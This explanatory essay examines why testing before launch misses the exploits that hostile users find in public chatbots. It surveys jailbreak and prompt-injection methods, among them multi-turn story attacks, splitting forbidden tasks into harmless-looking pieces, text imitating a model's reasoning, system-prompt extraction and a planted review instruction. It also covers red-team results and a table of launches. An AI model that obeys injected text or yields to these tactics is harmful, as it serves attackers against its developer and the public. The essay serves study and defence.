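# Why Testing Before Launch Underestimates Hostile Users of Public AI Systems

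## What is tested before an AI system is released, and who attacks it afterwards?

Companies test chatbots and other public AI systems before releasing them, but users often find ways to misuse them that the testers missed, sometimes within hours. Microsoft ran user studies and stress tests on Tay, a chatbot that talked with people on Twitter, before releasing it in March 2016. Within a day, users had gotten it to post racist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline.

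Chatbots now run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from an enormous body of text to continue whatever text they receive. Developers train these models further to answer helpfully and to decline certain requests. Pre-launch testing covers every check that a developer runs or commissions before releasing such a system to the public. A hostile user is anyone who deliberately tries to make the system do what its developer meant to prevent, whether for fun, attention, research, profit or harm.

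### Limits, and ways round them

Suppose a bookshop puts a chatbot on its website and does not want it to reveal the endings of detective novels. The shop writes this rule into the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, which users do not normally see. A customer who gets the chatbot to do his geography homework has found an exploit, which is any input or method that makes a system break its intended limits. If he gets it to name the murderer in a novel, he has found a jailbreak, an exploit that produces something the system's safeguards should have blocked.

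Jailbreaks vary widely in how much they unlock. A narrow jailbreak would get the bookshop's chatbot to reveal the ending of one novel and little else, while a universal one would get it to reveal every ending and most other things it should withhold. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, adds a lesser category, the minor jailbreak, which gets through only to requests that the developer blocks as a precaution and that are probably harmless. A headline saying that someone has "jailbroken" a model could refer to any of these. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It scores how far a method takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily someone could obtain it. A method that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating.

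In prompt injection, by contrast, the model wrongly treats a piece of text as instructions, and these override the developer's. For example, a publisher might plant a line in an online review telling any chatbot that reads it to recommend that publisher's books, and a shop's chatbot might obey. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) classes this as an indirect injection, and uses "direct" for cases where the user types the overriding instruction.

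The weakness arises because a model receives the developer's rules, the user's message and the contents of a web page in one stream, with tags to mark which is which. The programmer Willison (2026) summarises experiments by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which a passage's style influenced models more than its tag did. The researchers planted text that imitated a model's own private reasoning, then reworded it so that it meant the same but no longer sounded like it. The average share of attempts that got past the safeguards fell from 61% to 10%.

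Large developers supplement the model's own refusals with a safeguard classifier, a separate and smaller model that reads requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. In the bookshop, it would block any reply containing a culprit's name, even if a customer had talked the chatbot into writing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes a two-stage safeguard against the model's use in cyberattacks. A probe that reads the model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a classifier, which helps decide whether to block it. When a request is blocked, a weaker model answers instead on most of the company's products. Anthropic sets the classifiers to block some requests that are very likely innocent so that they catch more of the dangerous ones. Almost any developer could make a system harder to exploit by making it refuse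 more, so a high refusal rate is a poor measure of a safeguard unless the developer also reports how many legitimate requests were refused.

### The tests before release

The check that takes the least effort is a fixed list of requests that the developer sends to the model automatically. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, describes one that covers 16 areas of forbidden use in seven languages. The model gave harmless answers to 94.67% of the harmful requests with no system prompt, and to 99.53% with the system prompt that Anthropic uses on its own chat site, which contains safety instructions. A second list, of questions that touch on sensitive subjects but deserve an answer, measures how often the model refuses unnecessarily. To test longer conversations, Anthropic's policy experts write a character with an aim and a set of tactics, and another model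 talks to the model under test as that character.

Some lists consist of attacks, so they measure how well a model resists methods that somebody has already thought of. OpenAI had other models write prompts meant to jailbreak its earlier GPT models, then tried those prompts on the new one. On its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, OpenAI says, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons can overstate the newer model's improvement. OpenAI points out that older models were bound to do badly on its fixed set, because the attackers had designed the prompts to beat them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company also reruns jailbreaks found in previous rounds of testing.

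A red team is a group of people asked to attack a system to find new weaknesses. Google (2026) describes its testing as a mixture of large-scale evaluations and red-teaming. Companies now automate much of this work. Anthropic has a model without safeguards play a human attacker and lets it make up to 400 calls to the model under test. The attacker is told when a safeguard has blocked it, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try another route. Each task takes place in a sealed environment and has a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's files. An automatic check determines whether the attacker reached that goal. Whether the attacker succeeds is a harder question than whether the model ever gives a bad answer, and closer to what a criminal would care about.

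Developers also hire outside testers, and the card for Fable 5.1 describes their work in unusual detail. One firm, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to make the model reproduce attacks on publicly documented software flaws. It found no universal jailbreak and no complete attack using Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that one was work its policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had split a forbidden task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational. Four of those ten led to a working attack, in every case with a second, less capable model supplying the critical steps. Another firm, 10a Labs, ran over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. A third, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker to seek answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 that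 could serve good or bad ends. It obtained useful information on two, both from the second group. These are strong results for the safeguards, but Anthropic chose the firms, published the findings and decided which of Trajectory Labs' breaks counted.

Government testers have more independence. Those at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) pose as attackers and try to extract answers that break the company's own rules. By the time AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since August 2024, MeriTalk reports, and it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had carried out more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware, all of them voluntary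 for the developers. Under the 2026 agreements, Digital Policy Alert notes, developers may hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Testing a model in that state shows what it could do for a malicious user, but not how hard it would be for that user to get past the full safeguards.

Finally, trial users have no target. They are mostly employees who use the new model for their ordinary work while the developer watches for problems. They want the system to work, and few of them will try hard to break it. OpenAI also simulates this stage. It ran GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company and counted the cases in which the model overstepped its instructions. The company warns that the results are better evidence of risk within OpenAI than of safety outside it, because internal and external use differ.

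### What a system card reports

Developers publish the results in a system card, a document normally released with the model. The card for Fable 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. It covers the model's resistance to misuse, its capabilities, how it behaves when acting on its own, and whether its use could contribute to catastrophic harm. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house.

The figures in a card depend heavily on what was tested. OpenAI's jailbreak results for Astra describe the model without the classifiers that protect it in public use, so they understate the protection of the finished product. The number of attempts also matters. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect prompt injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of the time, counted per query. On a set of attacks collected by Gray Swan, an attacker with 15 attempts at each scenario would succeed at least once in an estimated 8.5% of cases.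 The two tests used different attacks, which explains some of the gap, but a reader who saw only the first number would think the model much more secure than a reader who saw only the second.

Companies sometimes release a model before publishing its model card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in the spring of 2025 without one. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that the documentation was "forthcoming". A week later Google had still not published it, so outsiders could not tell what the testers had looked for.

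### Who attacks afterwards

The people who attack a released system range from pranksters who want a chatbot to say something outrageous to criminals who want help with fraud or with breaking into computers. Some want an audience, which they attract by showing that they can break the newest model. Others want an answer that the system refuses to give them. Some attackers are after money. A rival company, for example, may try to copy a model by training its own on the answers, a practice called distillation, and Fable 5 has classifiers against that too. Governments worry most about people who want help with building weapons.

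Researchers who attack in good faith count as hostile users, because "hostile" describes what they do to the system and not their character. A safeguard cannot distinguish a professor from a thief if both type the same words, and anyone can use a method that a researcher publishes. But including researchers means that a long list of exploits does not show that much harm was done, and many of the people on it reported what they found to the developer.

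It is sometimes hard to say what counts as an exploit, because that depends on what the developer meant to prevent, and developers do not always specify this beforehand. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon got Claude Fable 5 to identify flaws in software after its safeguards had refused a more direct request. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report on their work, argued that the researchers had only asked for the repairs that defenders need every day, and that the model had done what it should. Anthropic described the case as borderline. SecurityWeek reported that the company also disputed another alleged jailbreak of the same model shortly after its release.

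### Three meanings of "underestimate"

The claim that testing underestimates hostile users can mean any of three things. Each requires different evidence and is tested in the sections that follow.

The simplest way that testing before release can fall short is that the testers miss an exploit. Anyone with a record of what they tried can check whether this happened. It probably happens with nearly every public system, and it is not much of a criticism by itself, because any search with limited hours will miss something.

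A more serious charge is that the developer underestimated how many attackers would come, or how skilled or patient they would be. Showing this requires a forecast made before the launch, and companies seldom publish one. Anthropic did so in the card for Fable 5, where it wrote that it expected its classifiers to "hold up for several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". A universal jailbreak on the first afternoon would have refuted that forecast, but a minor one would have been little evidence against it.

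The remaining possibility is that the developer expected the attacks and launched anyway. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully proof against jailbreaks, but it still releases models. Such a company may believe that its other safeguards will limit the damage, or that the benefits of release outweigh the misuse it foresees. It may be wrong on either point, but a larger red team would not necessarily have changed its decision. This explanation can also be true alongside the others. A developer may expect and accept jailbreaks in general, yet be surprised by how soon one arrives, through an input that none of its testers had tried.

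## How soon after launch does the first exploit appear?

The first public exploit often appears within a day or two of launch. The table lists fifteen prominent launches between 2016 and 2026. For ten of them, a user or security firm is known to have shared or claimed an exploit, eight times within three days. The interval runs from the day the developer announced or opened the system to the day someone publicised the exploit. A dash means that a news search found no well-documented exploit, though someone may still have broken the system.

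| System and launch | Testing the developer described | First widely shared exploit | Time elapsed | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay (Microsoft), 23 March 2016 | User studies and stress tests | Users got it to post racist abuse | Less than a day | Took it offline |
| Lee Luda (Scatter Lab), 23 December 2020 | Beta test with users | Forum members shared ways to draw it into sexual talk | About a week | Suspended it in January 2021 |
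| BlenderBot 3 (Meta), 5 August 2022 | Safety studies and workshops | Users and reporters posted antisemitic and false replies | Two to three days | Kept it online and defended the public trial |
| Galactica (Meta), 15 November 2022 | Bias and toxicity tests | Users had it write false science in a scholarly style | One to two days | Withdrew the demonstration on 17 November |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI), 30 November 2022 | Safety training informed by earlier models | Users posted role-play jailbreaks | About a day | Kept it online and blocked known methods |
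| Bing Chat (Microsoft), 7 February 2023 | Red-teaming with OpenAI | A student extracted the system prompt | About a day | Confirmed the text was genuine; later limited conversation length |
| Grok 4 (xAI), 9 July 2025 | Jailbreak tests, in a card updated in August | A security firm claimed a jailbreak | Two days | None known |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI), 7 August 2025 | About 5,000 hours of red-teaming | At least three groups claimed jailbreaks | Within a day | Said it was continually improving its safeguards |
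| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic), early February 2026 | Misuse tests in a system card | A security firm claimed to have obtained weapons instructions | Announced after five days | None known |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), 9 June 2026 | In-house and outside red-teaming | A researcher claimed to have got past its filters | Under two days | Disputed one early claim; added a new classifier |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI), 2026 | — | — | — | — |
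| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), 3 September 2026, to selected customers first | Internal and external jailbreak tests | — | — | — |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google), 30 September 2026, to vetted users only | Jailbreak tests and outside testing | — | — | — |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna (OpenAI), 7 October 2026 in ChatGPT | Jailbreak and prompt-injection tests | — | — | — |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), 9 November 2026 | Prerelease testing | — | — | — |

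*Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (Europa Press, 2026) reports that Fable 5's security was breached in less than 48 hours and credits a single security researcher. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the new classifier blocks one reported technique in over 99% of cases.

### From BlenderBot 3 to Claude Opus 4.6

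Meta opened BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that could search the internet, to adults in the United States on Friday 5 August 2022. Users first had to accept that it might make untrue or offensive statements and agree not to provoke it into making them. By Monday, users and journalists had posted replies in which it claimed that Donald Trump was still president and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories. Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's AI research, called the offensive replies painful to see but kept the trial open. She reported that users who gave feedback had flagged 0.11% of some 260,000 messages, or roughly 290, as inappropriate. A few screenshots were enough to make the news. Some of the bad replies answered ordinary questions from people who were not trying to provoke the chatbot, so it is unclear how many came from exploits.

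The later cases involve deliberate attacks, mostly by professionals. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. The security firm NeuralTrust jailbroke it two days later, according to SecurityWeek's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It’s ‘Nearly Unusable’ for Enterprise*. xAI's own figures seem to contradict this. *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes how xAI gave the model thousands of criminal requests in six languages, then repeated them with jailbreaks added. With a jailbreak in the user's message, the version on xAI's website answered about 1% of the requests, and the version for software developers answered almost none.

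Both results can be right. xAI placed its jailbreaks in the user's message or the system prompt, whereas the method NeuralTrust described works towards its goal over several messages, none of which looks dangerous alone. A model can refuse nearly all attacks of the first kind and still comply with the second. xAI's results are also for the versions that customers were using by 20 August, when it last updated the card, six weeks after launch. By then, Grok's system prompt contained a warning against jailbreaks, which xAI found greatly reduced their success. It is unclear from the card whether the warning was there at launch on 9 July.

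xAI (2026) again used a collection of single-message jailbreaks to test a later model, Grok 4.20, but it also gave outside evaluators an early version. The row for Grok 4.5 is empty because neither a model card nor a dated exploit is easy to find.

GPT-5 had far more documented testing behind it than Grok 4. OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025 after about 5,000 hours of internal and external red-teaming, a spokesperson said. That is roughly two and a half years of full-time work for one person. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 to answer dangerous questions as helpfully as it safely could, whereas it had trained earlier models to refuse them. Yet at least three groups of researchers claimed a jailbreak within a day of its release, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*.

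NeuralTrust said it obtained instructions for a petrol bomb after three messages by leading the model through a story. Tenable, another security firm, said it got the same result in four messages, starting with questions about history. The third group, SPLX, ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and gave the model a safety score of 13.6% without a safety-related system prompt and 57.1% with a basic one. SPLX called the bare model "nearly unusable" for companies, but ChatGPT users do not interact with the bare model, so the 13.6% score is a poor guide to what the public could do on launch day.

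OpenAI told SC Media that it was "continually improving safeguards", and neither confirmed nor denied the claims. The company had not promised that GPT-5 would be hard to jailbreak. The model's system card showed results comparable with two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, on a standard academic test of jailbreaks. The episode shows that thousands of hours of red-teaming did not prevent a quick break, but not that the break surprised OpenAI.

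The evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 is thinner. Five days after the model's release, AIM Intelligence, a security company in Seoul, announced that it had obtained instructions for making sarin gas and smallpox virus in 30 minutes. Intelligibberish's *Claude Opus 4.6 Jailbroken in 30 Minutes, Produced Bioweapon Instructions*, a post on a small website, adds that Anthropic had not responded publicly. Anthropic had chosen to cut the model's refusals of questions about AI safety research from about 60% to 14%, and the post claims that the attackers exploited this change. It offers no evidence for the link, and questions about AI safety research are very different from questions about sarin.

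Intelligibberish also argues that either Anthropic's red team missed the exploit, or the team found it and the company released the model anyway. Another possibility is that the instructions were wrong or incomplete, in which case Anthropic's testers may have seen similar answers and judged them harmless.

### When does the clock start?

The dates in the table are less exact than they look. Gülen (2025), in *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1*, reports that a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator broke OpenAI's downloadable GPT-OSS models within hours. The article gives the release date as 7 August 2025 but reproduces Pliny's announcement dated 6 August, which would mean he broke the models before their release. OpenAI had released them on 5 August. A two-day error can change the answer completely when exploits appear within hours, though it would hardly matter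 if they took months.

A harder problem is that large developers no longer open their strongest models to everyone on one day, so a model can have more than one launch date. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, but customers in its Daybreak programme got it first, and Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described wider access for ChatGPT's paying users as still to come. Astra's companion models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, have two plausible launch dates. OpenAI added them to Astra's system card on 22 September. They reached ChatGPT users around the world on 7 October, according to 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. An exploit found in Sol on 8 October would have appeared either one day or 16 days after launch, depending on the date chosen.

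The time from launch to first exploit is hardly a suitable measure for Google's launches that autumn, because Google restricted access to the models. On 30 September it introduced Gemini 4 Argon to cybersecurity defenders it considered trustworthy, and said it would open the model fully once its safeguards were ready, according to Caixin's *谷歌发布Gemini 4模型 强调安全防“越狱* (2026). The title of Kovacs (2026), *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, indicates that the defenders' version came without the usual safeguards, so they had little to jailbreak. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), has chapters on jailbreaks and on independent testing, but hostile users could not try the protected model until they had access to it. At the end of October, Google was holding back general access to its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, and testing it with partners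 instead (O’Shei, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon pairs automated patching with exploits*).

Claude Fable 5.2 is a clearer case because Anthropic offered it to all users, so the time to the first exploit can reasonably be counted from 9 November. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the model's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological misuse made this wide release possible. No break had become well known by early December, which is mildly encouraging, but it would be stronger evidence if anyone had recorded how many people tried.

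The other end of the interval is just as uncertain, because reports confuse different lengths of time, such as time spent working and time since launch. AIM Intelligence spent 30 minutes working on its bypass. Intelligibberish reports this as a bypass "within half an hour of the public release", although the post says only that the work began immediately after the release and that the announcement came five days later. The same firm reportedly broke Google's Gemini 3 Pro in five minutes, a figure that Android Authority took from a Korean newspaper. Recording that as five minutes after launch would be a mistake.

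Neither figure includes the time attackers had spent developing their methods. NeuralTrust attacked GPT-5 with a technique it had invented before the model's release. Pliny's attack on GPT-OSS used the same basic approach as his attacks on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, according to Gülen. A break on the first day may therefore mean that an old method still works after small changes. That makes the speed less surprising, but the developer could have tried the old methods too.

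Counting attempts would avoid some of these difficulties. In one of its tests of Astra, OpenAI used automated attackers that could read the model's replies and change tactics. They had a fixed number of attempts, and the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. Sol and Luna reportedly did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every number of attempts tested. Such results can be compared between models tested in the same way. Time since launch is harder to compare, because ChatGPT and an obscure chatbot may face very different numbers of attackers on their first day.

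### What counts as an exploit?

The exploits in the third column of the table differ greatly in how much harm they could do. The student who extracted Bing Chat's system prompt got the model to reveal text that Microsoft wanted to keep hidden. This embarrassed the company but did not tell anyone how to hurt people. The instructions that AIM Intelligence says it obtained could contribute to mass murder if they were accurate. Grouping the two makes sense only for measuring how soon somebody crossed a line that the developer had drawn.

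Petrol bombs fall somewhere between the two. SecurityWeek calls them a common test for proving a jailbreak. They suit that purpose because a chatbot should clearly refuse the request, yet an answer adds little to what is already easy to find. But a model that explains how to make a petrol bomb may still refuse to help with a nerve agent, particularly if a separate classifier screens for that subject. xAI, for example, had filters on Grok 4 specifically for biological and chemical weapons. None of the quick breaks of GPT-5 was shown to be a universal jailbreak.

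Screenshots cannot show how serious a jailbreak was. Pliny posted screenshots of GPT-OSS apparently explaining how to make the nerve agent VX, methamphetamine and malware. They are good evidence that the model had stopped refusing, but an expert would have to check whether the chemistry was right, preferably without publishing the answer. If the table included only universal jailbreaks that produced verified, dangerous information, it would have hardly any entries.

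### Who reports a break?

The evidence is stronger for the early claims. Tay's abuse was public, Meta acknowledged BlenderBot 3's offensive replies, and Microsoft confirmed that Bing Chat's leaked prompt was real. The exploits alleged from 2025 onwards are more alarming, but most of the claims come from security companies, and the developers have disputed them, answered in general terms or said nothing.

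These companies have a commercial reason to attack new models quickly. A firm that breaks a famous model in its first week gets press coverage alongside OpenAI or Google, and its potential customers are the businesses deciding whether to use that model. Promptfoo, which makes a tool for testing AI systems, began assessing GPT-5.2 immediately after its release on 11 December 2025. The assessment took about half an hour. According to a summary of D'Angelo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment*, one kind of attack spread over several messages succeeded 78.5% of the time. That figure may well be accurate, but a finding that the model had withstood half an hour of attack would have been much less useful to the firm and might not have been published.

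The table can't show how often new systems are exploited within three days of launch, because it lists famous launches, several of them famous partly because they went wrong. It leaves out the many chatbots that few people ever attacked, and the systems that developers held back, which the public had no chance to exploit. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI pulled the planned release of GPT-6.1 over security worries, according to Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*.

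Secrecy can cause the opposite error and make the recorded times too long. A criminal who finds a useful exploit has good reason to keep it secret, because the developer will try to block a method that appears in the news. For a system with a genuine public exploit, the recorded time is therefore an upper bound on the time to the first successful attack. For a system with a dash, a successful attack may already have happened without becoming public.

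Gülen remarks that, over about a year and a half, Pliny had broken nearly every major OpenAI release within hours or days. This is the closest thing to a rate, and it is more informative than separate headlines because it follows one attacker through one company's successive launches. But the article does not list the launches or describe the exceptions implied by "nearly". A proper estimate would require choosing the launches in advance, giving the same attackers the same number of hours on each, and publishing all the results, including those for models the attackers failed to break.

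Even a reliable rate would not show how much harm the exploits did. Tay's output was itself harmful, because the bot posted abuse where its targets could read it. The weapons instructions could hurt people only if someone followed them. The researchers who announced that they had broken GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 were testing the models, and the reports of their work do not describe anyone using the answers to make a weapon.

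## Why do many users find what a small test team misses?

OpenAI's red-teamers spent about 5,000 hours on GPT-5, yet outsiders claimed to have jailbroken it within a day of its release. The outsiders may have been cleverer than the testers, but they did not need to be, because the public makes far more attempts than a test team can. A team that makes a few thousand attempts will probably miss an exploit that rarely works, but users who make a few million between them will probably find it.

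### The arithmetic of a rare exploit

Suppose each attempt at an exploit has a 1 in 100,000 chance of working, independent of the other attempts. A single attempt fails with probability 0.99999, so a team that makes 10,000 attempts has a probability of 0.99999^10,000, or about 90%, of missing the exploit, even if it does nothing wrong.

After launch, the public makes a million attempts. On average, ten succeed, and the chance that all million fail is about 1 in 22,000.

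In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this is very close to e^(−np), where e is about 2.718 and np is the expected number of successes. For the exploit in the example:

| Attempts | Expected successes | Chance that none succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.005% |

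To have a 95% chance of finding this exploit, the team would need 300,000 attempts, thirty times as many as it made. The second row shows that an average of one success does not guarantee one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. The model would produce one harmful answer a day on average, but none on 37% of days.

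The public also gets through its attempts quickly. If 10,000 users attack a system at once, they match 1,000 hours of testing in six minutes. They would match OpenAI's 5,000 hours on GPT-5 in half an hour, and the 74 hours that Trajectory Labs spent on Fable 5.1 in 27 seconds. A famous chatbot could plausibly attract 10,000 attackers, since that is only one in a thousand of ten million users. If each attacker makes ten attempts an hour, the first success in the example comes after an hour on average, so the number of attackers alone could produce an exploit on the first day.

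### What a clean test proves

A system may still be unsafe even if all 10,000 of a test team's attempts to break it failed. If an event has not happened in n cases, one can be 95% confident that its probability is at most about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which the statistician Hanley published in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded surgeons of the rule, since they too may be tempted to conclude that a procedure is safe when none of their patients has come to harm.

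The 3 comes from the formula above. The upper bound is the success rate at which a clean test, one in which every attempt fails, would happen only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−np) equal to 0.05 gives np ≈ 3, so p ≈ 3/n. For 10,000 attempts, the bound is 3 in 10,000, so a clean test of that size is compatible with 300 successes in a million public attempts.

The bound is a pessimistic limit, not a forecast. In the earlier example, the team would usually get the same clean result if the true rate were low enough to give the public only ten successes instead of 300. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule partly because the pessimism compounds when several bounds are combined. If a developer ran a separate clean test of n attempts for each of 16 kinds of misuse, adding the 16 bounds would give 48/n, but the 95% bound on the sum of the 16 rates is only 3/n.

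*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences against an automated attacker that tried to make AI systems leak secrets. Only one prevented every leak, a filter written in ordinary program code that checked each answer before delivering it. It faced 15,000 attacks, so by the rule of three, its true leak rate could still be as high as 1 in 5,000.

Strictly, the rule does not apply to this test, because the attacker learned from its failures, which means the attempts were not independent. Surviving 15,000 attempts by an attacker that learns is probably better evidence of a strong defence than surviving 15,000 from a fixed list. But the task also suited the defence, because a program can search an answer for a secret it already knows, whereas it cannot easily recognise every piece of dangerous advice.

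### Different people find different exploits

An attacker needs only one of the many exploits in a real system, and the defender may not have found that one. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson wrote in *Why Information Security is Hard* that "different testers find different bugs", and he illustrated this with a hypothetical program containing a million bugs. A tester would need a billion hours on average to find any particular bug. In a year, an attacker who tests for 1,000 hours finds one bug, while a defender with 10,000 times as many hours finds about 10,000. The chance that the attacker's bug is among them is only 1%. (Anderson's text gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which do not follow from his assumptions.)

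Fixing everything the testers find may therefore make little difference. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 exploits, and each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding any given one. In 10,000 attempts the team finds about 95 of them, and the developer blocks them all. With 905 exploits remaining, about one in 110 of the public's attempts still succeeds. In this case the developer had a warning before launch, because about one in 100 of the team's own attempts succeeded.

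Anderson mentioned a way around this problem, which is to find one repair that removes many bugs. A safeguard classifier is such a repair because it works no matter which exploit produced the forbidden answer.

Evidence from ordinary software also suggests that a crowd finds more because its members differ. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 schemes on HackerOne, a website through which companies pay outsiders for reporting bugs. Each researcher found a limited number of bugs in any one scheme, and each further bug quickly became harder for them to find. The total depended mainly on the number of researchers, and doubling that number multiplied the bugs found by about 2.1, by the paper's estimate. Product size may explain some of this, since a large product may both attract more researchers and contain more bugs. But if the pattern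 holds for AI systems, 1,000 hours split among five testers will reveal fewer flaws than one hour from each of 1,000 users, so comparing hours alone understates the public's advantage.

The number of attempts can also overstate how much a team has tested. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes paid testers who repeatedly reused a template, changing only a word or two. They earned more by finishing more tasks, and the template let them do so with little thought. Ten thousand attempts of this kind explore far less than the formula implies. Members of the public repeat themselves as well, but they make so many attempts that many different ones remain.

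### Skill, machines and languages

Professional testers are more likely than ordinary users to succeed on any given attempt, which narrows the gap. If each of the team's attempts is ten times as likely to succeed, its 10,000 attempts are equivalent to 100,000 ordinary ones, and the chance of missing the exploit falls from 90% to 37%. But the testers would have to be 100 times as good to match a million ordinary attempts. The public also includes some experts, who may be as good as anyone on the team and can keep trying for months.

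Developers can also make more attempts by automating them. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models, particularly by prompt injection. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found more working attacks than human red-teamers did in the same scenarios. With enough computing power, such a model could make as many attempts before launch as the public makes afterwards. That would remove the test team's disadvantage in numbers, but no number of attempts would reveal a kind of attack that the testers never try.

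A test team that works only in English will not notice weaknesses that appear only in other languages. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, warns that safety training can become less effective when users write in languages other than English. The problem is worse for languages with little training text and for messages that mix languages. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) compares four leading models in US English and Mexican Spanish. The models' vulnerability rankings differed between the two languages, so a developer cannot estimate a model's vulnerability in Spanish by adding a fixed amount to its English result.

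Models can be easier to jailbreak in widely used languages than in rarer ones. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) covers ten languages and six models. In languages with plenty of training text, models tended to be safer against direct harmful requests but more vulnerable to jailbreaks. An English-speaking team may therefore be testing in a language where jailbreaks are relatively easy to find. The public still has an advantage because it can try every language, including those the team did not test.

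Testers' backgrounds may also affect what they find. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) reports on 20 people from groups that are common targets of stereotypes, who spent up to 45 minutes each trying to draw harmful output from a model. Of their 82 attempts, 52 succeeded. They may have known insults and assumptions that other testers would not think of, but the success rate alone does not show that other testers would have done worse.

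### Persistence and adaptation

The formula has so far treated an attempt as a single draw, but a language model's answers vary, so a user who gets a refusal may get a different answer by asking again. Angell and colleagues gave five small models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B's most probable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they collected 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

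Another model judged whether the answers were harmful. With 10,000 answers to every request, even rare mistakes by that model would inflate these totals. A large crowd can together repeat a request 10,000 times, though few users would do so alone, and a company might well notice one who did. A test that asks each question once measures only the first answer.

Most attackers change their request after seeing a refusal, so their probability of success rises as they learn. Wallace and colleagues compared two attackers with the same number of queries. One made independent attempts, while the other revised its attack after seeing each result. The second attacker succeeded more often, especially when both had many queries.

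A fixed list of attacks cannot adapt. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* that defences which pass fixed tests often fail against adaptive attackers. These attackers broke most of the 12 defences examined over 90% of the time, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

Later work found the same problem in systems that use tools on a person's behalf. According to *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. The adaptive attacks covered only 40 cases selected as vulnerable, so the rate across all cases may be lower.

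Adaptation therefore widens the gap when a developer has relied on fixed lists, but it can narrow the gap when the testers adapt too, because they often have more information to learn from than the public does. GPT-Red, for instance, sometimes had access to everything its target did after an attack, and often to the probabilities that the target assigned to each piece of text. An outsider attacking a commercial chatbot usually sees only the answer.

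### One discovery serves everyone

Attackers also copy each other. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024, where users uploaded jailbreaks and voted on which ones worked. A visitor could copy the most popular jailbreak from the top of the page without having to find one themselves.

Because users share methods that work, the average of ten successes in a million attempts is far too low. Suppose the first success comes after 100,000 attempts and the person who found the method posts it. If one in a hundred of the remaining 900,000 attempts uses it and it always works, there will be 9,000 further successes.

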